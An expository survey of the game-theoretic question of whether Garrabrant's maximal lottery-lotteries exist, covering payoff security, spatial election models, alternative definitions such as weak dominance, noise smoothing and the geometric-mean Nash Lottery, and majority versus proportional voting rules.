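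Reny (1999), in *On the Existence of Pure and Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibria*, introduced a general test for discontinuous games called better-reply security. In a zero-sum game, it is enough to check payoff security, which requires that whatever a player earns at any pair of strategies, the player has some strategy that earns at least almost as much even if the opponent's strategy changes slightly. This is stronger than the stable-reply condition, which requires it only when both players use the same strategy, where the payoff is zero.

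The compromise election satisfies only one of the two conditions. X is a stable reply to everyone because it never loses. But payoff security fails, because X earns 4/9 against Bob's limit, while no reply earns more than 3/9 against the strategies just before that limit. A general existence theorem therefore can't depend on payoff security, which fails even in an election with an obvious solution.

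Payoff security also has to be checked for randomized choices, not just single ones. Carmona shows that the Sion–Wolfe game is payoff secure when the players name single numbers but not when they randomize. In Garrabrant's game, the check has to cover every lottery-lottery that an opponent might use.

The stronger condition gives an exact equilibrium instead of an approximate one. Reny's paper also contained a condition for symmetric games that resembles the stable-reply condition. *Corrigendum to On the Existence of Pure and Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium*, by Ewerhart and Reny, later gave an example showing that the symmetric-game condition, as originally worded, was too weak to guarantee an exact symmetric equilibrium.

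The computer-checked proof shows that a maximal lottery-lottery does not always exist, so the exact version of the conjecture is false. This does not by itself refute the weaker statement about margins, because a game can lack an exact solution and still have strategies that come as close as anyone likes. Barelli and colleagues give a simple example in which one player has no optimal strategy but can get within about 1/k of the value for every whole number k.

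### Two parties that offer lotteries

Political scientists had been studying nearly the same game for decades. Two parties each announce a policy, which they may choose at random, and every voter supports the party whose policy they prefer. If the policies are lotteries over candidates, this is Garrabrant's game, with Alice and Bob as the parties.

McKelvey and Ordeshook (1976) made a similar conjecture in *Symmetric Spatial Games Without Majority Rule Equilibria*. They noted that the minimax theorem covers elections with finitely many policies, which might be the most realistic case because parties cannot distinguish infinitely many positions. For infinite policy spaces, they conjectured that solutions always exist, though they saw that the jumps in payoffs were an obstacle.

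This literature differs from Garrabrant's problem in two main ways. Most of these models reward a party only for winning a majority, so a 51% victory is as good as a unanimous one, whereas Garrabrant's vote-share payoff counts every vote. The models also often assume strictly concave utilities, meaning that a voter who likes two policies equally prefers a compromise between them. A voter who maximizes expected utility is indifferent between two equally good lotteries and any mixture of them, so results for strictly concave utilities do not carry over automatically. Even with this assumption, Duggan (2004) reports in *Candidate Objectives and Electoral Equilibrium*, a survey of these models, that nobody knew whether equilibria exist in general.

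Duggan (2007), in *Equilibrium existence for zero-sum games and spatial models of elections*, proved that an equilibrium exists with three voters. The method does not extend to every finite electorate, because an example with nine voters violates a key condition of the theorem, though that election may still have an equilibrium. The same paper gives a new proof of Gerald Kramer's 1978 theorem, which guarantees an equilibrium with a continuum of voters. Duggan and Jackson (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium and Deep Covering in Multidimensional Electoral Competition*, confirm that the three-voter approach does not extend to larger numbers. Their own existence theorem applies to a different game, in which indifferent voters need not toss a fair coin.

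Barelli and colleagues obtained broader results from a condition they call payoff approachability. It requires that a party at a tie can do at least as well by moving slightly to a policy that avoids ties. They show that this condition guarantees an equilibrium and that the value of the game does not depend on how ties are broken. The table compares their results with Duggan's.

| Result | Voters' utilities | Available policies | Payoff and ties |
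|---|---|---|---|
| Duggan, three voters | Strictly concave in the standard model | Convex space | Majority win, fair coins |
| Barelli and colleagues, few voters | Typical concave utilities | At least as many dimensions as voters, minus one | Majority win, special tie-breaking rule |
| Barelli and colleagues, continuum of voters | Strictly quasiconcave, with a sketch for linear | A ball | Majority win, ties count as zero |
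| Barelli and colleagues, Colonel Blotto | Linear | All divisions of a fixed budget | Vote share, fair coins |

The continuum result comes close because it includes a sketch for linear utilities on a ball. The set of lotteries, however, has a corner for each candidate, and the difficulty arises at these corners. Barelli and colleagues describe a seven-voter election over lotteries among three outcomes in which payoff approachability fails at a corner. The outcome at that corner beats every other lottery by at least 4 votes to 3, so moving slightly away from it turns a tie with it into a loss. As in the compromise election, the condition fails at a valid solution.

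They also construct elections with no value. In one, the permitted policies form two separate triangles. Policy a beats every policy except b, and b loses to every policy except a. Between a and b, two voters always choose b, one always chooses a, and the other two toss coins, so b wins with probability 3/4. Policies close to a beat b but lose to a. Whatever strategy a party chooses, its opponent has a reply that beats it by at least 1/48 on average. This election uses the majority-win payoff and has a gap between its permitted policies, so it does not translate directly into an election over lotteries.

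The result for Colonel Blotto helps show that a maximal lottery-lottery exists whenever each voter gives a positive utility to one favourite and zero to everyone else, even if the groups of supporters have very different sizes. This extends the solution for three equal groups in the anarchy election. If one candidate is the favourite of at least half the voters, electing that candidate outright is maximal. Otherwise, each group of supporters is a battlefield worth its share of the electorate, and the Blotto result applies. Barelli and colleagues show that their existence result still holds when the payoff is the number of votes and fair coins decide ties.

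Payoff approachability holds here because a party that offers everything to one group can move a little probability to all the others. The party then wins every tie in which both parties had offered those groups nothing, and it risks losing only the first group. A compromise candidate has no such move, because any shift towards one side displeases the other.

A later paper, *Equilibrium existence in games with ties* (Olszewski and Siegel, 2023), does not help much. It proves that an equilibrium exists if, wherever payoffs jump, the payoffs players could get by deviating separately add up to more than their combined payoff. Most of its applications are auctions and contests, where payoffs jump only when players choose the same action. In Garrabrant's game with finitely many voters, payoffs also jump when the players choose different lotteries that some voter likes equally.

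Their condition fails in any election with a lottery Condorcet winner. When both parties offer that winner, payoffs jump nearby, but a party that deviates always loses. More generally, the condition cannot hold if payoffs jump at a solution, since neither player can gain by leaving a solution. It therefore suits auctions, where a bidder can usually break a tie profitably by bidding slightly more, but is poorly suited to elections in which the best choice is to stay at a tie.

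## A 51-to-49 election: definitions that guarantee existence and what they give up

Some elections have no maximal lottery-lottery, so a rule that considers every lottery and always gives an answer needs a different definition. Readers of Garrabrant's posts suggested several, and political economists had already studied another. A two-candidate election shows how much each one changes the outcome. In it, 51% of voters give X a utility of 1 and Y a utility of 0, and the other 49% do the reverse. Garrabrant's rule elects X for certain.

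### Losing at most half the time

A commenter on *Open Problem in Voting Theory* proposed weak dominance. A weakly dominates B if a random voter prefers B's draw at most half the time:

P[v(B) > v(A)] ≤ 1/2.

This matches the original definition when no voter is ever indifferent, but is easier to satisfy when some are. If 40% of voters prefer B's draw, 10% prefer A's and 50% are indifferent, A passes the weak test but fails the original one.

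Some lottery-lottery always weakly dominates every other. The commenter's proof replaces the payoff at each jump with the whole interval of values around it, then applies Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for proving that equilibria exist. The limit argument that fails for the original definition also proves existence here, because a voter who strictly prefers one lottery to another still does after both change slightly. If voters preferred some rival to the limit more than half the time, they would also prefer a nearby grid lottery to a late grid solution more than half the time, which is impossible because no grid solution loses that often on its own grid.

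Garrabrant replied that the condition is too weak, because a candidate whom everyone likes best would need to win only half the time. Suppose the outer draw is a coin toss between that favourite and a candidate whom everyone hates. Voters prefer a certain win for the favourite only when the toss selects the hated candidate, which happens exactly half the time. In the 51-to-49 election, a coin toss between "X for certain" and "Y for certain" also meets the condition, so X's chance of winning can fall from 1 to 1/2.

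The commenter then suggested replacing 1/2 with 1 − p and using the highest p that any lottery-lottery can achieve. A highest p always exists, again because strict preferences remain strict under small changes. This amounts to giving Alice every tie, and Barelli and colleagues prove that in a broad class of games, a player who wins all ties has an optimal strategy. The stronger condition elects a unanimous favourite for certain, and it does the same for X in the 51-to-49 election, with p = 0.51.

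However, it can reject a lottery Condorcet winner, as this election with seven voters shows:

| Number of voters | Preferences |
|---|---|
| 2 | Z over X over Y |
| 1 | Y over Z over X |
| 4 | X and Y equally, both over Z |

X beats every other lottery. If the rival gives Z no chance, X wins 2 to 1 with four voters indifferent. If the rival gives Z any chance, those four voters prefer X, so X wins again. But three voters prefer Z to X, while no more than two prefer any lottery to Y. The stronger condition therefore ranks Y above X, even though X beats Y, because it counts only the voters who prefer a rival and ignores those who prefer X.

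### Choosing how to count indifferent voters

In Garrabrant's game, an indifferent voter counts for neither side, which has the same average effect as tossing a fair coin. Duggan and Jackson instead treat voters as players, who may toss a biased coin or pick a side when indifferent. Their proof builds on a theorem by Leo Simon and William Zame, which guarantees an equilibrium if one can choose suitable payoffs wherever payoffs jump.

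The result holds for two vote-maximizing parties, any compact set of policies and any finite number of voters, so it applies to lotteries over candidates. The equilibrium can be symmetric, with both parties using the same strategy and each voter ignoring which party offers which policy. So every finite electorate has a lottery-lottery that no rival beats, provided voters break ties in the right way.

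This removes the jump in the compromise election, where X's payoff doubled at the limit because voters 2 and 3 each became indifferent in one comparison. If each of them votes for Bob's mixed lottery in that comparison, X's payoff stays at 2/9.

A voting rule, however, must specify in advance how to count indifferent voters. The theorem shows that some way of counting works for each electorate, but the way that works can differ between electorates and between pairs of lotteries. If a voter values two lotteries equally, her ballot gives no reason to count her for one over the other. Duggan and Jackson left open whether equilibria exist when indifferent voters must toss fair coins.

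They did suggest returning to fixed tie-breaking by finding an equilibrium with flexible ties and then showing that changing how voters break ties would make no difference. This could work for particular elections, but not for all, since some have no maximal lottery-lottery.

### Adding a little noise

Another commenter on *Open Problem in Voting Theory* proposed changing the electorate slightly instead of changing the definition. The procedure adds a little random noise to voters' utilities, so that they have a continuous density, finds a maximal lottery-lottery for the smoothed electorate, and repeats this with less and less noise. The output lotteries have at least one limit, and the rule uses such a limit to choose the winner. The limit need not be the output of a maximal lottery-lottery for the original electorate.

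The smoothed electorate always has a solution, even though its payoff still jumps when Alice and Bob choose the same lottery. In the 51-to-49 election with a tiny amount of noise, Alice earns about 0.02 if her lottery gives X a slightly higher chance than Bob's, about −0.02 if it gives X a slightly lower chance, and 0 if the two lotteries are the same. The jump stays the same size however close the lotteries get.

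Smoothing preserves majority rule here, since X still beats every other lottery when the noise is small. More generally, the procedure elects any lottery Condorcet winner whose victories survive small changes to the electorate.

The commenter was less sure about lottery independence. Different sequences of smoothed solutions might have different limits, and the procedure has no principled way to choose the same limit after someone adds a lottery to the ballot. Also, if the procedure adds noise to each candidate's utility separately, a lottery on the ballot no longer has exactly its expected utility. To avoid this, the procedure would have to identify which candidates are lotteries and calculate their utilities after adding noise to the others.

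The commenter suggested fixing this by using the centre of mass of the smallest convex set that contains all the possible limits. This works if adding a lottery to the ballot only relabels the points of that set, but it can fail if the set gains a dimension. For example, if a triangle collapses onto one of its sides, with the third corner landing on one end, the triangle's centre of mass lands a third of the way along the side from that end, not at the side's midpoint. The commenter described the whole proposal as "raw thoughts".

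### Multiplying utilities instead of counting votes

The most thorough attempt is *(Geometrically) Maximal Lottery-Lotteries Exist* (2024), by the LessWrong user lorxus. It replaces the majority comparison with a score for each lottery-lottery, the geometric mean of the voters' expected utilities, which for N voters is the Nth root of their product. One lottery-lottery dominates another if its score is at least as high.

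In the 51-to-49 election, a lottery that elects X with probability p has the score

p^0.51 × (1 − p)^0.49,

which is highest at p = 0.51. Electing X for certain scores 0, because 49% of voters get nothing and a single zero makes the whole product zero. So X wins 51% of the time under this rule, instead of always.

In the anarchy election, the new rule gives the same result as Garrabrant's. No lottery gives the three voters a total utility above 1, and three numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. The best lottery therefore gives each voter a 1/3 chance to lead and scores 1/3, compared with ε for anarchy.

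Existence is now easy to prove. A small change in a lottery changes each voter's expected utility only slightly, so the score is continuous, and a continuous function on a compact set always reaches a maximum. The score doesn't jump at ties, because it depends on how much utility each voter gets and not on which of two lotteries is ahead. Cycles are also impossible, since every lottery-lottery has a single score.

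But the geometric rule doesn't need an outer draw. Its score uses each voter's expected utility after both draws, which depends only on the output lottery, so an ordinary lottery is enough. In the anarchy election, the fixed equal draw and the hemisphere solution both score 1/3, although only the second is maximal under Garrabrant's definition.

lorxus argued for the change with this election:

| Share of voters | A | B | C |
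|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 48% | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.55 | 1 |

Garrabrant's rule elects A with certainty. lorxus called this absurd, because B would be only slightly worse for the majority and better for everyone else. B scores 0.08 and A scores 0. Yet B is almost worthless to the 48%, and the geometric rule gives B no chance either. It elects A with probability 0.51 and C with probability 0.49, which scores 0.385. The example supports giving the minority a share of the probability rather than choosing B.

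### Is it still the same rule?

Garrabrant replied that the post had not proved the conjecture, because it had redefined a maximal lottery-lottery as the Nash bargaining solution, which was already known to exist. John Nash's solution is the agreement that maximizes the product of everyone's gains over what they would get if talks failed. Garrabrant likes Nash bargaining and dislikes majority rule, but had proposed lottery-lotteries as the best version of majority rule. Under Nash bargaining, a majority's shared favourite can lose.

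lorxus accepted this and agreed that the post did not prove that Garrabrant's maximal lottery-lotteries exist. James Payor, another commenter, had suggested adding "Geometric" to the title to avoid confusion, and lorxus changed the title accordingly.

Payor also asked whether the two layers still had separate jobs, which they do not, and how voters should choose the zero points of their utilities. The zero points matter because adding a constant to all of a voter's utilities can change the result under the geometric mean, though not under Garrabrant's rule. Suppose the 51% who prefer X now give Y a utility of 0.5 instead of 0. With only two candidates, they still rank all lotteries in the same order, but X's chance of winning falls from 51% to 2% because these voters now look fairly content with Y.

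If every voter had to give 0 to her least favourite candidate, adding a candidate with no chance of winning could cause the same change. Suppose everyone likes this new candidate, Z, least, and the 49% give 0 to both X and Z. If the 51% value Y halfway between X and Z, they must now give Y 0.5, so X's chance falls to 2%. Payor took zero to stand for what happens if a voter wrecks the whole process. This makes sense for a negotiation, but an election usually has no such outcome for voters to measure from.

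In a sequel, lorxus proposed replacing consistency and participation with a criterion called modularity. It requires that when two electorates merge, the combined result score at least as well, with each electorate weighted by its size, as letting either electorate decide alone or drawing one of them at random to decide. The geometric rule passes automatically because it chooses the highest-scoring result, and all of these results are among its options.

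The replacement is not really needed, since the geometric rule satisfies both original criteria, consistency and participation, apart from ties. If the same lottery scores highest in each of two electorates, it also scores highest in the combined one. If the rule switches to a different lottery when a new voter joins, the new lottery must score at least as well as the old one with her included. The old lottery already scored highest among the other voters, so the switch cannot leave her worse off. This is an advantage over Garrabrant's rule, for which the argument for consistency failed.

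lorxus also concluded that the solution is far from unique. This is true of lottery-lotteries, since many of them have the same output. The outputs can differ too, but only in ways that no voter cares about. If two of the best lotteries gave some voter different utilities, an even mixture of them would score higher than either. lorxus gives an example with two voters, one of whom values only A and the other only B, while both value a compromise C at 1/2. Electing C is then worth exactly as much to each voter as tossing a coin between A and B.

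### The Nash Lottery

The same rule already existed as the Nash Lottery, which Heitzig and Simmons (2020) describe in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*. They applied a method for dividing resources fairly to the probability of winning. The Nash Lottery maximizes the sum of the logarithms of voters' expected ratings, which is the same as maximizing their geometric mean.

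They show that it gives groups of voters power in proportion to their size. A group of m voters out of N can guarantee any candidate at least an m/N chance by giving that candidate the top rating and every other candidate 0. If the candidate's chance were lower, moving a little more probability to that candidate would raise the sum of the group's logarithms by more than it lowered the sum of everyone else's. They also prove that only the logarithm has this effect.

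The later paper *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino, 2024) adds a tie-break that makes the output unique. Among the lotteries with the highest score, it maximizes the score again using the square roots of the ratings, then the cube roots, and so on. If ties remain after all the steps, it takes the centre of mass of the remaining lotteries. In lorxus's example this elects C for certain, because the square root of 1/2 is about 0.71, while a coin toss between A and B is still worth 1/2.

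Changing one rating can also have a strange effect on the Nash Lottery. Suppose voter 1 rates three options 1/2, 1/6 and 0, and voter 2 rates them 0, 3/4 and 1. The first option wins with probability 1/4 and the second with probability 3/4. If voter 1 raises her rating of the first option to 1, the first and third options each win with probability 1/2, even though she rates the third at 0 and it had no chance before.

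### Majority power or proportional power

The random ballot, also called random dictatorship, also distributes power proportionally, but it gives a compromise no chance unless some voter likes it best. A reader of Garrabrant's posts proposed keeping the majority comparison but allowing only lotteries that every voter rates at least as highly as a random ballot.

To compare these rules, add a candidate C to the 51-to-49 election and let every voter value C at 0.9.

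| Rule | X and Y only | With C | Anarchy election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garrabrant's rule | X for certain | X for certain | 1/3 to each voter |
| Geometric mean | X 51%, Y 49% | C for certain | 1/3 to each voter |
| Random ballot | X 51%, Y 49% | X 51%, Y 49% | 1/3 to each voter |
| Majority rule with random-ballot minimum | X 51%, Y 49% | X 46%, C 54% | 1/3 to each voter |

With C available, the random-ballot minimum guarantees the 49% a utility of 0.49, and the majority takes everything above that, ending up with about 0.95. Under the geometric mean, both groups get 0.9. The minimum also does not by itself guarantee that a winner exists, because the payoff can still jump when voters are indifferent between two of the lotteries that remain.

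The election with C is a strong argument for proportional power. Garrabrant's rule gives the majority 1 and the minority 0, when both could have had 0.9. If the same two groups vote on many issues, the 49% may never get anything they want. A proportional rule gives the majority a reason to accept a compromise, because if it insisted on X, it would get X only 51% of the time. Heitzig and colleagues conjecture that the Nash Lottery still produces such compromises when groups vote strategically, though they prove this only for a different method of their own.

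The case for majority rule is stronger when there is no good compromise. With only X and Y on the ballot, maximizing the geometric mean gives Y a 49% chance of winning, although more voters prefer X. It also lets even one voter in a hundred secure a 1% chance for a candidate whom the other 99 consider a disaster. Majority rule also does not require a zero point for each voter's utilities, which is hard to define and easy to misreport.

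Heitzig and Simmons compared ten methods in more than 2.5 million simulated decisions, scoring satisfaction from 0% for a voter's least preferred option to 100% for her favourite. The Nash Lottery averaged about 61%, the same as a simple Condorcet method, which was the closest relative of Garrabrant's rule in the comparison. Four common majority methods, including plurality and approval voting, averaged about 67%, and the random ballot about 57%. The Nash Lottery also relied heavily on chance, since its most likely option won only about 53% of the time on average.

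Heitzig and colleagues recommend proportional methods for frequent, low-stakes decisions, where luck evens out, but not for large, infrequent elections. In their experiment, people chose whether to divide real money by plurality voting or by one of the proportional methods. A sizable share chose the proportional method, but participants in the majority strongly preferred majority rule.
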